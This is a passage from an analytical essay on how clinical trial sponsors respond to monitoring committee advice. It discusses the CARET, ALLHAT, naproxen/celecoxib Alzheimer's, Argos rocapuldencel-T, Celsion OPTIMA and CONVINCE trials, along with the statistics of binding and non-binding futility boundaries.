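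The four members split evenly. Those who wanted to stop argued that two trials were unlikely to show the same harm by chance and that the participants came first. The others pointed out that the boundary had not been crossed, that no known mechanism could explain such a rapid effect, and that stopping would damage other trials of beta-carotene. The chair declined to use the casting vote because both views seemed valid, and the committee asked for another interim analysis in June 1995. When it met again that September, the excess had continued at about the same rate, and calculations showed that a benefit was extremely unlikely even if the harm stopped. Members voted unanimously to recommend stopping the pills.

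NCI called in a second panel only at that point. Its three biostatisticians reviewed the statistical side of the recommendation and agreed with the advice. One of them had served on the monitoring committee of the Finnish trial. Oncology NEWS International's *The CARET and the Stick* reports that NCI left the decision to the study's leaders, who voted unanimously to stop. They did so in January 1996, about four months after the committee's recommendation.

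### What a second panel adds and what it costs

| Trial | Committee's vote | Second panel | Panel's conclusion | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary Drug Project, high-dose estrogen (1970) | 7 to 5 against stopping in lower-risk men | Standing board of five | Stop in all men | 1 day |
| CARET (1995) | Unanimous for stopping, 13 months after a tie | Three biostatisticians convened by NCI | Stop | Up to about 4 months |
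| ALLHAT, doxazosin (2000) | Closely split, count not given | Three experts convened by NHLBI | Stop | 18 days, including the director's decision |

A second panel is most useful when the disagreement is about something its members know more about than the first committee did. In ALLHAT the main doubt was about heart failure diagnoses, and NHLBI added a specialist in heart failure. In the Coronary Drug Project, it may have helped that the board had no part in running the trial. In CARET the statisticians confirmed what the committee had already agreed, which may have reassured NCI but did not change the advice.

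A new panel is less clearly helpful when experts disagree about values, such as how much harm to accept for a firmer answer. The ALLHAT panel had no new data. If the whole profession had been evenly divided, three experts picked at random would still have produced a majority for one side, and all three would have agreed about one time in four. A small panel asked for a consensus will usually reach one, which makes the sponsor's decision easier but not necessarily better. In CARET, new data helped more than new advisers could have. Miller, Buring and Williams, who sat on its committee, thought in hindsight that the delay was correct because the further results persuaded the members who had wanted to continue.

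ALLHAT spent only 18 days on its second panel. Furberg, quoted in *Don’t pick doxazosin for first line therapy*, put the risk of heart failure at about 1% a year on chlorthalidone and 2% on doxazosin. Among some 9,000 people taking doxazosin, that is about 90 extra cases a year, or four or five in 18 days and about 45 in the six months between the first warning and the split vote. Both estimates are probably somewhat high, since the gap between the groups opened mainly in the first year of treatment. In CARET, rates in *Risk Factors for Lung Cancer and for Intervention Effects in CARET* (Omenn, Goodman and colleagues, 1996) imply about 12 extra lung cancers a year. That would mean about 13 during the wait after the tied vote, and about four in the months between the unanimous advice and the decision to stop. Omenn and colleagues also reported 17% more deaths among people taking the vitamins,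 so cancer cases alone understate the harm.

The choice of members matters more than the delay. NHLBI picked the ALLHAT panel after its own staff had seen the results and drafted the letters for stopping. There is no sign that it picked people for their views, and the committee's chair supported the move. But a sponsor that can choose new advisers after hearing the first ones could pick people likely to give the answer it wants, and a company with a product at stake has more reason to do so. In CARET, for example, an outside epidemiologist whom NCI had included in its first discussion of the Finnish results insisted for some time afterwards that stopping the trial was completely unjustified. If NCI had put that expert on the second panel in place of one of the statisticians, it might have received divided advice about a recommendation that its committee had made unanimously.

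The Coronary Drug Project avoided this problem because its board was in place before there were any results to dispute. A modern trial could do the same by naming the second panel, or an independent person to choose it, before the first interim analysis. It would also need to refer every closely divided vote to the panel, including votes to continue, so that the sponsor could not seek a second opinion only on advice it disliked.

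## The ADAPT Alzheimer's prevention trial: treatment suspended without advice to stop

NHLBI stopped doxazosin and estrogen after its committees had split. In the Alzheimer's Disease Anti-inflammatory Prevention Trial (ADAPT), the monitoring committee recommended continuing, but a week later the steering committee overrode that advice and suspended both drugs under test. The cardiologist Steven Nissen attacked the decision in a medical journal in 2006, and three of the trial's leaders replied the following month.

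### The trial and its committee

People who regularly take anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen seem to develop Alzheimer's disease less often. The ADAPT Research Group's safety report, *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events* (2006), cites a pooled analysis of three observational studies in which people who had taken the drugs for at least two years had a hazard ratio of 0.42 for the disease. As with hormones, though, the people who chose the drugs may already have been healthier.

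ADAPT compared two of these painkillers, naproxen and celecoxib, with a placebo in healthy older people. Bayer sold naproxen over the counter as Aleve. Pfizer sold celecoxib, one of a newer group of drugs called COX-2 inhibitors, as Celebrex. Between March 2001 and December 2004, six US clinics enrolled 2,528 people aged 70 or over who had a close relative with dementia. Investigators randomly assigned 726 to celecoxib, 719 to naproxen and 1,083 to placebo. They planned up to seven years of follow-up, which would give them an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in Alzheimer's disease. The National Institute on Aging (NIA), part of NIH, sponsored the trial, and the two companies supplied the pills.

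Participants had no pain that the drugs could treat, so their only possible benefit was protection from a disease they might never have developed. While the trial was still recruiting, the consumer group Public Citizen objected that the drugs could harm healthy people and were unlikely to help them, and that the consent forms left this out.

The monitoring committee met twice a year to review results by treatment group, and it advised both the steering committee and the NIA. It had four independent voting members according to the safety report, but five according to the group's *Naproxen and celecoxib do not prevent AD in early results* (2007). Three people from the trial attended without a vote: the NIA's project officer, the director of the centre that handled the data, and a consultant on the epidemiology of Alzheimer's disease. They represented the steering committee, so the group running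 ADAPT was not blind to the comparison between treatments, although a company's steering committee should be.

### From the committee's advice to FDA's order

On 30 September 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx, another COX-2 inhibitor, after a trial found that it nearly doubled the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. ADAPT's participants became nervous. *Painkiller trial halted over heart fears* (Marris, 2004) quotes John Breitner, who led ADAPT, as saying that the team was "having a devil of a time keeping people on the medicine".

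The committee met on 10 December. More people had had heart attacks and strokes on naproxen than on placebo, but the members judged the risk minor and recommended continuing. Marris and Harris (2004), in *A 4th Painkiller Is Tied to Increased Heart Risk*, both spoke to Breitner and give that date. KFF Health News' *Study Links Pain Reliever Naproxen to Cardiac Risks*, a digest of newspaper coverage, gives 10 September, citing the *Baltimore Sun*. September is probably a mistake, since the two reporters agree and the dates differ only in the month. The date matters because Vioxx was still on sale on 10 September, but by 10 December the members had had ten weeks to consider its withdrawal.

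On Friday 17 December, Pfizer announced that celecoxib had increased heart problems in a trial to prevent colon polyps, growths that can become cancerous. According to the Johns Hopkins Arthritis Center's *Pfizer Releases Statement on Cardiovascular Safety of Celecoxib (Celebrex)*, that trial's monitoring board had found about 2.5 times as many major heart and stroke events on celecoxib as on placebo. At ADAPT's dose, the hazard ratio was 2.3. A similar trial sponsored by Pfizer had found no increase, but it also ended.

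ADAPT's steering committee consulted the NIA and the chair of the monitoring committee, and voted the same day to suspend celecoxib. It also suspended naproxen and enrolment. Breitner's team spent the weekend telephoning participants to tell them to stop taking their pills.

On Monday 20 December the NIH director's office reviewed ADAPT's heart data and sent them to FDA. An NIH official told Breitner and Curtis Meinert, the director of the data centre, that there would be a press conference that day. On 23 December FDA placed a clinical hold on ADAPT and the other prevention trials of celecoxib. The steering committee made the suspension permanent on 31 March 2005.

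The word "override" describes the decision on naproxen better than the decision on celecoxib. The monitoring committee did not know about the polyp trial's results on 10 December, so its advice on celecoxib was out of date a week later. But it already knew about the excess of heart problems on naproxen, and the steering committee had no important new evidence about naproxen when it suspended the drug on 17 December.

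### The heart and stroke results

The investigators compared the groups on several combined outcomes, each counting only a person's first event. The broad outcome covered heart attack, stroke, heart failure, transient ischaemic attack (a brief stroke whose symptoms pass) and death from heart disease or stroke. Nissen relied on a narrower one that left out heart failure and transient ischaemic attack. The safety report also counted people who started taking drugs for high blood pressure during the trial.

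| Comparison with placebo | People with events on the drug | People with events on placebo | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celecoxib, broad composite | 28 of 717 | 37 of 1,070 | 1.10 (0.67 to 1.79) |
| Naproxen, broad composite | 40 of 713 | 37 of 1,070 | 1.63 (1.04 to 2.55) |
| Naproxen, narrower composite | 23 | 22 | 1.57 (0.87 to 2.81) |
| Celecoxib, new treatment for high blood pressure | 160 of 440 | 164 of 644 | 1.56 (1.26 to 1.94) |
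| Naproxen, new treatment for high blood pressure | 147 of 427 | 164 of 644 | 1.40 (1.12 to 1.75) |

In ADAPT, celecoxib, the drug in the headlines, looked nearly harmless to the heart. Naproxen, which many cardiologists thought slightly protective, looked worse. If the broad result for naproxen was right, the drug was causing a heart problem or stroke in about six of the roughly 700 people taking it each year.

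The evidence that naproxen caused harm was weak. The investigators had not specified the composite outcomes in advance, and the naproxen result is statistically significant only when the extra events are included. Staff checked some reported events with participants' doctors, and three physicians who did not know the treatment groups classified the deaths, but the trial had no set procedure to verify heart attacks and strokes. KFF Health News' *Safety Concerns About Pain Medication Naproxen Might Be ‘Overblown’* reports that Breitner told the *Wall Street Journal* that the evidence was "not really" significant and that the researchers had to combine several side effects to find it.

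The blood pressure results are much firmer. If the drugs had no effect, a difference as large as the one for naproxen would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand, and one as large as that for celecoxib less than once in ten thousand. Doctors can treat high blood pressure, so it is a lesser harm than a stroke, but it makes some effect on the heart more plausible. Neither Nissen nor the trial's leaders mentioned these results in their exchange.

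### Who made the decision

Nissen (2006), in *ADAPT: The Wrong Way to Stop a Clinical Trial*, blamed NIH. He wrote that officials alarmed by the news about celecoxib decided to look at ADAPT's heart data, saw a marginal difference for naproxen and abruptly stopped the trial. Breitner, Martin and Meinert (2006), in *The Suspension of Treatments in ADAPT*, replied that the steering committee was ultimately responsible.

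The dates support the reply, since the steering committee acted on the Friday and the director's office reviewed the heart data the following Monday. NIH's *Use of Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs Suspended in Large Alzheimer's Disease Prevention Trial* (2004), the press release issued that Monday, also attributed the decision to the investigators. All this evidence comes from people who took part, but their accounts agree, and Nissen's only evidence of an earlier order from NIH was press reports.

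Still, NIH had encouraged the mistake by listing the apparent increase in heart problems on naproxen among the reasons for the suspension in its press release. Breitner told reporters the same day that the naproxen signal had not led to the suspension, and when the results came out two years later, NIH (2006) conceded that those data had not been enough on their own to warrant interrupting treatment. By then many people taking naproxen for pain had read that it might damage their hearts. FDA's *Naproxen Information* (2004) warned that the risk "may increase". Breitner and colleagues agreed with Nissen that the publicity was lamentable and somewhat misleading. In February 2005 an FDA advisory panel recommended leaving naproxen out of any heart warning on these painkillers, according to The Tan Sheet's *Naproxen Could Serve As NSAID Safety Trial Standard, Advisory Panel Says*.

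Nissen's complaint about access to the data holds up better. NIH let its staff and leading investigators see unblinded results, which Nissen thought would tempt them to interfere. In ADAPT, the steering committee faced that temptation. It suspended naproxen partly because continuing with naproxen alone would have implied that it was safer than celecoxib, which the trial's own data did not support. Without those data, the committee could not have reasoned this way. Pfizer's announcement alone would have given it a reason to stop celecoxib but much less reason to stop naproxen.

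Nissen also argued that the steering committee and the monitoring committee should have resisted NIH and, if that failed, publicly disavowed the decision. Since the steering committee made the decision, only his argument about the monitoring committee still matters. Breitner and colleagues mention consulting the monitoring committee's chair, but they don't report what the chair advised or whether the other voting members had a say. A telephone meeting of four or five people would have settled whether the committee still stood by its advice on naproxen.

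### Whether harm needs the same proof as benefit

Nissen's statistical argument is that repeated looks at the data raise the chance of a false positive. The most common stopping boundary, named after the statisticians O'Brien and Fleming, therefore requires overwhelming evidence early in a trial, and Nissen argued that it would have ruled out stopping ADAPT. This is correct for the naproxen result. With five equally spaced looks, the boundary is a Z-score of about 4.6 at the first look and 3.2 at the second. The Z-score for naproxen was about 2.1 on the broad composite and about 1.5 on the narrower one.

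Breitner and colleagues answered that such rules typically guard against claiming a benefit too early. Investigators collect safety data to protect participants, and they stop for harm on far less certain evidence than they would need to declare that a drug works. Breitner's group thought this applied especially to ADAPT, in which healthy people would take pills for years with no expected short-term benefit.

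They are right on the principle, and boundaries for harm are usually looser for that reason. But the evidence still has to meet the looser boundary. The naproxen result would have come close to the Women's Health Initiative's boundary for breast cancer, but the hormone researchers had chosen that disease as their main safety concern before they saw any data. ADAPT's own committee was free to use a looser standard for harm, and it had just decided that the naproxen excess was not worrying enough to justify stopping.

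A more serious problem with the argument is that the investigators did not rely on it for naproxen. They told FDA's advisers in February 2005 that the safety data alone would not have led them to suspend either drug. Constantine Lyketsos, who presented the results at that hearing, said the issue was "more of practicalities than of our internal data", according to BioSpace's *The Naproxen Risk That Wasn’t*. Susan Molchan, who directed the NIA's programme of Alzheimer's trials, told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had stopped for "nonscientific reasons".

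The argument works well for celecoxib because the evidence came from another trial, which had reported more than twice the rate of heart problems at the same dose. ADAPT's own figures were reassuring, and their confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.79 excludes a doubling, but it does not rule out a substantial increase among healthy volunteers. The FDA panel concluded unanimously in February 2005 that all COX-2 inhibitors raise the risk of heart problems, as California Healthline's *FDA Advisory Committee Recommends COX-2 Inhibitors Remain on Market* reported.

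### The practical reasons for stopping naproxen

A trial of naproxen against placebo would have needed new consent forms, and seven institutional review boards would have had to approve them. That justifies a pause of some weeks or months, but it does not explain why the trial had to end. The trial could also have withdrawn the white capsules from everyone and kept the blue tablets blinded, because every participant took both and at least one of the two was a placebo.

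Reluctance to imply that naproxen was safe is also a weaker reason than it sounds. The investigators could have told participants that a weak and uncertain signal had appeared. Some members of the estrogen committee had similarly wanted to tell participants about the stroke risk, for which the evidence was stronger.

The better reason for suspending treatment was that participants were leaving. Many had threatened to drop out after the news about celecoxib, and Breitner told Marris that when word got out, "we were doomed". Blinding made matters worse, because people on naproxen or placebo could not know that they weren't taking celecoxib. With many people off their pills, continuing might have exposed the rest to some risk without ever answering the trial's question.

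Breitner and colleagues also pointed out that FDA's hold would have stopped all the treatments six days later whatever they had decided, and that getting permission to resume would have taken months. Their decision therefore made little difference to what participants took that winter. But the hold came after the decision, so it can't have been a reason for it. It also applied to trials giving celecoxib, so it does not show that FDA would have refused a naproxen trial in the spring.

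### Whether investigators should outrank the committee

Breitner and colleagues argued that investigators are ultimately responsible for the people they study. Investigators, unlike monitoring committees, report to institutional review boards. On this view, a committee's advice to continue cannot relieve an investigator of the duty to stop.

This argument is partly right. Breitner's staff had enrolled the participants, knew them and would have had to explain any heart attack to their families, while the committee members had no relationship with them. It would be strange to make doctors keep giving patients a drug they believe may be harmful because a group of advisers thinks the evidence is too thin.

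However, reporting to a review board adds less than it seems to, because the boards worked from blinded data and could not have checked whether the investigators or the committee had read the naproxen results correctly. Being responsible for participants also does not make someone a better judge of the evidence. The steering committee made its decision amid what Breitner called a "tremendous degree of public panic", and trials have a separate monitoring committee largely to shield the judgement of their data from that sort of pressure.

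If responsibility for participants gave investigators the final word on safety, they could also keep treating people after the committee had advised them to stop. Breitner and colleagues were defending a suspension, and nothing suggests that they wanted this, but their principle as written does not rule it out. A better principle would be that responsibility for participants entitles investigators to be more cautious than the committee, but not less cautious.

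They also proposed a "mother test": given what is now known, would you have advised your ageing mother to keep taking the ADAPT treatments? None of the trial's leaders could say yes. The question is a good way to think about healthy volunteers, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because it was asked in 2006, with hindsight, and about both drugs at once. The question in December 2004 was whether someone's mother could reasonably stay on either naproxen or placebo after hearing about the weak signal. The committee's advice a week earlier suggests that its members thought she could. Some participants might have agreed, and a new consent form would have let them decide.

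### What stopping cost

NIH had spent about $26 million on ADAPT, but the trial had too few cases to show whether the drugs prevent Alzheimer's disease. By the usual formula, a trial needs roughly 250 cases in each comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in risk. The 2007 paper reported 32 across all three groups. The estimated risk was higher on both drugs than on placebo, with hazard ratios of 1.99 (0.80 to 4.97) for celecoxib and 2.35 (0.95 to 5.77) for naproxen. A researcher commenting on Fagan's *Safety Concerns Halt ADAPT Trial* predicted that we would probably never know whether these drugs reduce the risk of the disease.

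Later findings suggest the participants lost little from the suspension. Breitner and Lyketsos (2014), in *Three Cardinal Lessons from ADAPT*, called the final results null and thought better preliminary data could have prevented the trial's problems. Breitner later led a smaller trial in which people at high risk of Alzheimer's disease took naproxen or a placebo for two years. Alzforum's *Closing the Book on NSAIDs for Alzheimer’s Prevention* reports that the drug did not improve their cognition or the biological signs of the disease, and caused side effects.

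The heart risk of naproxen is less settled. Nissen cited a review of observational studies that put the relative risk at 0.97 (0.87 to 1.07), but people in such studies are not assigned a painkiller at random. A later pooled analysis of trials suggested that naproxen was less dangerous to the heart than similar drugs, but in 2014 FDA's advisers voted 16 to 9 against putting that claim on the label (American College of Cardiology, *FDA Advisory Panel*, 2014). Being safer than celecoxib would not make naproxen safe, as the ADAPT investigators had noted about earlier comparisons. ADAPT was one of the few long trials that compared naproxen with a placebo, so stopping early also lost evidence useful to the many people who take it for pain.

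### A binding recommendation to continue

If the steering committee had been obliged to follow its monitoring committee's advice, on 17 December it would have had to keep giving older people celecoxib at a dose just linked to a doubling of heart problems. The monitoring committee had recommended continuing before any of its members knew about the link. That would be hard to defend, so a binding recommendation to continue would at least have to lapse when important new evidence appeared. Someone would have to decide whether the evidence was important enough, and if the sponsor made that decision, the rule would constrain the sponsor very little.

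Naproxen is the harder case because the committee had considered the evidence and the outside news was about another drug. On balance, I still think a binding recommendation would have been wrong.

 

Participants could have stopped taking their pills, and the review boards and FDA could each have stopped the trial whatever the committee advised. A binding rule could therefore only have forced reluctant investigators to keep offering a drug to healthy people who had little to gain from it. Suspending treatment unnecessarily would have delayed an answer, but continuing it wrongly could have caused heart attacks and strokes.

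A duty to consult is easier to defend. The steering committee could still suspend treatment at once on its own authority, but the full monitoring committee would have to review the suspension before it became permanent, and the sponsor would have to publish the monitoring committee's advice along with its own reasons. In ADAPT this would not have made participants less safe, because nobody was taking the drugs between 17 December and 31 March. The monitoring committee could have used those fifteen weeks to judge whether to restart the trial with naproxen alone, and publishing its advice might have corrected the impression that it had found naproxen dangerous.

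If the NIA had worked under the Greenberg condition, it could not have ended the trial without a recommendation from its advisers, and a conversation with one chair would probably not have been enough. That condition would have been reasonable for the permanent decision, but applying it to the suspension would have kept people on celecoxib until the committee could meet.

Other trial leaders could misuse the freedom to suspend treatment without a committee's advice to stop. ADAPT's leaders gave up a trial they had spent years on. According to the safety report, Breitner also held a share of the royalty rights to two patents on using such drugs to prevent Alzheimer's disease. That share would presumably have been worth more if the trial had succeeded. Suspending the drugs went against both interests, so there is little reason to doubt that the leaders were worried about their participants.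 But a company that wanted to drop a trial for business reasons could claim the same worry, and outsiders would find that hard to check without the committee's own account of the data.

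## The Argos kidney cancer trial: the company continued after advice to stop

In February 2017 a monitoring committee advised Argos Therapeutics, a small company in North Carolina, to end its main trial for futility. The company kept the trial going for another 14 months. ADAPT's leaders had been more cautious than their committee, whereas Argos was more hopeful than its own. (By coincidence, Argos had also named its trial ADAPT.)

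### The treatment and the interim results

Argos made rocapuldencel-T separately for each patient. The company took genetic material from the patient's tumour and loaded it into the patient's own dendritic cells, which show other immune cells what to attack. Doctors then injected the cells back into the patient six times in the first 24 weeks and every three months after that.

Between January 2013 and July 2015 the Argos trial enrolled 462 people with newly diagnosed kidney cancer that had spread. Two-thirds received the injections plus sunitinib, a standard drug, and the rest received sunitinib alone. Patients and doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. The main outcome was survival. According to BioWorld's (2017) account of a call with investors, the trial's design assumed that patients would typically live 16 months on sunitinib alone and 22 months on the combination, a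 hazard ratio of 0.708. The trial needed 290 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

The committee's third interim analysis came after 217 deaths, 75% of the planned number. Argos Therapeutics (2017) reported that median survival, the time by which half the patients had died, was 27.7 months on the combination and 32.4 months on sunitinib alone. The hazard ratio for death was 1.10, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.46. The futility boundary was 0.98, so the trial would have passed this analysis if the death rate had been just over 2% lower on the combination than on sunitinib alone. The committee recommended stopping, although it noted that patients generally tolerated the injections well.

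The trial had little chance of succeeding by this point. By a rough calculation, it needed a final hazard ratio of about 0.78 to reach the usual standard of significance at 290 deaths. To bring the ratio down from 1.10, the combination would have had to reduce the death rate by more than two-thirds, relative to the control group, over the remaining 73 deaths. The designers had hoped for a reduction of about 30%.

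### Why the company continued

Argos argued that the data were immature. More than half the patients in each group were still alive, and the median follow-up was 20 months. Treatments that train the immune system can take a long time to work, so the survival curves may separate only late in a trial. The committee had applied a boundary that assumed shorter survival and made no allowance for a late effect. Robert Figlin, one of the two principal investigators, encouraged the company to continue and wanted longer-term data before deciding whether the treatment worked.

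The argument that benefits may appear late is reasonable, but Argos could have made it before the trial began. On the investor call, Figlin illustrated late benefits with an immune treatment for kidney cancer that the FDA had approved in 1992. Argos could have chosen a later interim analysis or a stopping boundary that allowed for a delayed benefit. Ellenberg's view that committee members should raise such objections at the start applies at least as well to a sponsor.

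The company also looked for support in interim data from the first 154 patients to enrol, who had the longest follow-up. Their hazard ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.56 to 1.36). A delayed benefit would produce that pattern, but so could chance, and Argos chose the subgroup after seeing the overall result. Most of the apparent advantage arose because control patients in the subgroup had a median survival of 22.2 months, ten months shorter than the whole control group. The treated patients' median was only 2.4 months longer than that of treated patients overall.

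The other evidence came from immune responses. In a release about a conference presentation, Argos Therapeutics (2017) reported that, among people who had received at least seven doses, those with larger increases in memory T cells (immune cells that remember a target) tended to live longer. None of the 25 patients with the largest increases had died. But a patient had to survive most of a year to receive seven doses, and healthier patients may respond better to a vaccine and live longer. The comparison also left out the control group, so it could not show that the injections had prolonged anyone's life.

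Mike King, an analyst on the call, asked how many treatments had ever shown a benefit after a committee advised stopping at 75% of the planned deaths. King knew of none. Jeff Abbey, the chief executive, did not name one. He replied that showing a benefit under the original statistical plan was a different question from showing a late benefit.

### What FDA agreed to and how the trial ended

After meeting with FDA that spring, Argos Therapeutics (2017) said the agency had agreed with its plan to continue the trial to 290 deaths and would review a proposal to go further. Only the company's account of the meeting is public, and even by that account FDA did not endorse the treatment's prospects. Abbey had already told investors that the agency was unlikely to approve the treatment based on this trial alone. FDA had little reason to object, because the committee had raised no safety concern and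 the decision to continue was the sponsor's.

The company then proposed to judge the trial on four main outcomes instead of one, in an amended plan it described in April 2018 (Argos Therapeutics, 2018). The first was still overall survival, but after 375 deaths instead of 290. By the same rough calculation, the combination would have had to cut the death rate almost in half from February 2017 onwards to succeed on this outcome. The others were the share of patients who survived five years, survival among patients still alive at the February 2017 analysis, and survival among patients followed for at least 12 months, leaving out anyone who had died in the first year.

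The last two outcomes were seriously flawed because random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start of a trial, but not necessarily among the people still alive a year or two later. Both outcomes also discarded early deaths, and Argos knew from the interim results that those deaths had not favoured its treatment. Most sponsors are kept blind to the interim comparison because knowing it could influence which outcomes they choose.

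A further analysis in April 2018, after 51 more deaths, again gave a hazard ratio of 1.10, now with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.42. Survival was also not favourable among patients who had been alive in February 2017, the most direct test of a late benefit. Argos Therapeutics (2018) announced that it would end the trial, about 22 deaths short of the original target and before the amended plan had produced a result.

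The company was failing by then. BioPharma Dive reported that its shares lost more than 66% of their value on the day it announced the committee's advice. Argos soon cut its research staff and dropped its plans for commercial manufacturing, so it was not spending as if it expected the trial to succeed. It raised about $23 million by selling shares between June 2017 and March 2018, which would presumably have been harder without a trial in progress. Foster (2018), in *Declaration of Matthew Foster in Support of the Debtor's Chapter 11 Petition*, listed three remaining employees and debts of $21 million when the company filed for bankruptcy in November 2018. According to WilmerHale (2019), its law firm, Argos sold substantially all its assets to an affiliate of two other biotechnology companies. Continuing the trial against the committee's advice probably did not cause the bankruptcy, because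 the failed interim analysis had already destroyed most of the company's value.

The abstract in *Table S1 from Results of the ADAPT Phase 3 Study of Rocapuldencel-T* (Figlin, Tannir and colleagues, 2023) says that the trial ended on 17 February 2017 for lack of efficacy. That may be the date of the committee's advice. The abstract does not mention that the company rejected the advice, or that the result was unchanged after 51 more deaths.

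Continuing to follow the patients was defensible because enrolment had finished in 2015, only about 67 people were still receiving injections, and longer follow-up could show whether there was a late benefit. But Argos should not have tried to rewrite the main outcome, because a positive result on the new terms would have convinced few people who knew how the company had chosen them.

### Celsion's liver cancer trial

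Some companies accept advice to stop for futility. Conroy (2026) reported in *Investigators to Discontinue Trial of Eftilagimod Alfa in Frontline NSCLC* that the developer Immutep was ending a lung cancer trial on its committee's recommendation. Celsion took longer to decide in 2020, when it received weaker advice than Argos had.

Celsion's OPTIMA trial tested ThermoDox, a chemotherapy drug inside tiny fatty capsules that release it when heated, in more than 550 people with liver cancer. All of them had a procedure that destroys tumours with heat, along with either ThermoDox or a placebo. In July 2020, Celsion (2020) announced that the committee had recommended it "consider stopping" the trial. The hazard ratio for death was 0.903, and the futility boundary was 0.900. Because the result was so close to the boundary and uncertain, the committee left the final decision to the company.

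| | Argos trial | OPTIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard ratio for death at the interim analysis | 1.10 | 0.903 |
| Futility boundary | 0.98 | 0.900 |
| Share of planned deaths | 75% | 80% |
| Committee's advice | Stop | Consider stopping |
| Time before the company ended follow-up | 14 months | 7 months |
| Findings after further follow-up | Hazard ratio still 1.10 | No reason to continue |

Celsion's position was worse than its closeness to the boundary suggested. The trial could have reached the usual standard of significance only if patients on ThermoDox had died at less than 40% of the placebo group's rate over the last fifth of the planned deaths.

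Like Argos, Celsion said that its data might be immature. *Ongoing Analysis of Unblinded Study Data Suggests Data Maturity May be at Issue* (2020) singled out 26 consecutive deaths between September 2019 and March 2020 that did not fit the earlier pattern. Without them, the results resembled those of the subgroup in a previous trial that inspired OPTIMA. But these deaths made up most of the new information since the first interim analysis, so removing them largely restored the earlier, more favourable results. Celsion also pointed out that six of the eight deaths since the latest interim analysis were in the placebo group. If the drug had no effect, a split at least that favourable would happen about one time in seven.

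Celsion handled its doubts better than Argos did. It sent the data to NIH and to a contract research company for separate analyses, and its chief executive told investors that a reversal was unlikely. In February 2021, Celsion (2021) reported that neither analysis supported continuing, and it ended follow-up at 185 deaths. It also decided not to pursue some subgroups that seemed to benefit. Celsion could afford to end the trial because it had about $58 million in cash and another cancer treatment in development.

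### Binding and non-binding futility boundaries

Statisticians also call a futility boundary "binding" when the calculation of the trial's error rate assumes that the trial will stop if its results fall short of the boundary. The term does not mean that anyone can force the sponsor to stop, but if the sponsor continues, the calculation is wrong.

Suppose a trial has one interim analysis, when half the data are in, and stops for futility if the Z-score is below 1. A positive score means that patients on the treatment are doing better. The trial's designers accept a 2.5% risk of declaring a worthless treatment effective. Without an interim analysis, the final score would have to reach 1.96 to keep the risk at that level.

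In 1,000 such trials of treatments that do nothing, about 841 fall below 1 at the halfway point and stop. If all 1,000 had run to the end, 25 would have reached 1.96 by luck, but about five of those are among the trials that stopped. That leaves about 20 false successes, fewer than the 25 the trial's designers were willing to accept, so they can lower the final threshold to about 1.85, which brings the number back to 25.

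At the lower threshold, 32 of the 1,000 trials would succeed if all of them ran to the end. The futility rule stops seven of these early. If sponsors ignore the rule, all 32 succeed, and the error rate rises from 2.5% to about 3.2%.

| Final threshold | If the Z-score is below 1 at halfway | False successes per 1,000 worthless treatments |
|---|---|---|
| 1.85 (binding) | Sponsor stops | 25 |
| 1.85 (binding) | Sponsor continues | 32 |
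| 1.96 (non-binding) | Sponsor stops | 20 |
| 1.96 (non-binding) | Sponsor continues | 25 |

If a sponsor overrides a binding boundary and goes back to a threshold of 1.96 for that trial alone, the overall error rate would still be about 3.0%, because trials that pass the halfway point would still use 1.85. Correcting the error rate fully requires applying the 1.96 threshold to every trial from the outset.

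Sponsors therefore usually plan with non-binding boundaries. They keep the threshold at 1.96, so they can continue after a poor interim result without raising the error rate above 2.5%. If a trial without an interim analysis had a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, adding this futility rule would reduce the chance to about 85%. Making the rule binding would recover only about one percentage point.

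A non-binding boundary protects the error rate only if the final test stays the same. It would not have protected the error rate under Argos's plan to replace the main outcome after seeing the interim results.

### When the advice to stop is about harm

Argos and Celsion could take their time because neither trial's committee had reported a danger to patients. Delay is more serious when a committee advises stopping for harm, as it did in CARET, although there is no sign that NCI meant to refuse that advice.

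The European regulator has warned that if a monitoring committee and a sponsor cannot reconcile their views, the committee may feel it has no choice but to ask the ethics committee or the regulator to stop the trial. *Preserving Trial Integrity After Receiving an Unanticipated IDMC Recommendation* (2023), a guide from Cytel, a company that provides statistical services to sponsors, quotes this warning and advises sponsors to prevent such a situation by naming a senior person who has no part in the daily running of the trial. That person can discuss the advice with the committee and ask to see the unblinded results.

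A committee's threat to go to the regulator is credible when patients are in danger, because a regulator can order a trial to stop, but much weaker when the committee's advice is about futility. According to the company, FDA knew of the committee's recommendation in the Argos trial and still agreed to let it continue.

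## The CONVINCE trial: the sponsor stopped for business reasons

In 2000, the sponsor of CONVINCE, a trial of a blood pressure drug, closed the trial two years early and cited only "commercial reasons". Unlike Argos, which had advice to stop and kept its trial running, the sponsor stopped with no sign that the monitoring committee had advised it to. It had not seen the results.

### The trial and its closure

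CONVINCE (Controlled Onset Verapamil Investigation of Cardiovascular Endpoints) tested a slow-release form of verapamil, which the drug company G.D. Searle sold as Covera. Verapamil is a calcium channel blocker, a type of drug that lowers blood pressure by relaxing blood vessels. According to the Associated Press, researchers devised the trial and sought company funding after suggestions that older, short-acting drugs of this type might be linked to cancer and heart problems.

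The trial began in 1996 and enrolled 16,602 people at 661 centres in 15 countries. Participants were 55 or older, with high blood pressure and at least one other risk factor, such as diabetes or smoking. Half took verapamil and half took a standard drug, either a diuretic or the beta blocker atenolol. The main outcome was a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular disease. The investigators wanted to show that verapamil was about as good as the standard drugs. They planned to follow participants for five years and needed 2,246 people to have one of these events. They raised the enrolment target to about 16,600 during the trial because more people than expected were stopping verapamil.

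In April 2000 another drug company, Pharmacia, acquired Searle, and the trial closed that year. HealthDay's *A promising blood pressure trial cut short* (2003) reports lead investigator Henry Black's view that, as far as the researchers could tell, the company had stopped the trial for "business reasons" connected largely with the merger. Pfizer, which had bought Pharmacia by then, told AP that it had only limited information about the study.

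Black said that neither the company nor the researchers knew the results until they analysed the data after the closure. Only the monitoring committee had seen them. Neither HealthDay nor AP reports whether the company consulted the committee or when the members learned of the decision. Because the company did not know the results, it could not have closed the trial to hide bad ones, so the early end left the findings imprecise but did not bias them.

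### What the early end cost

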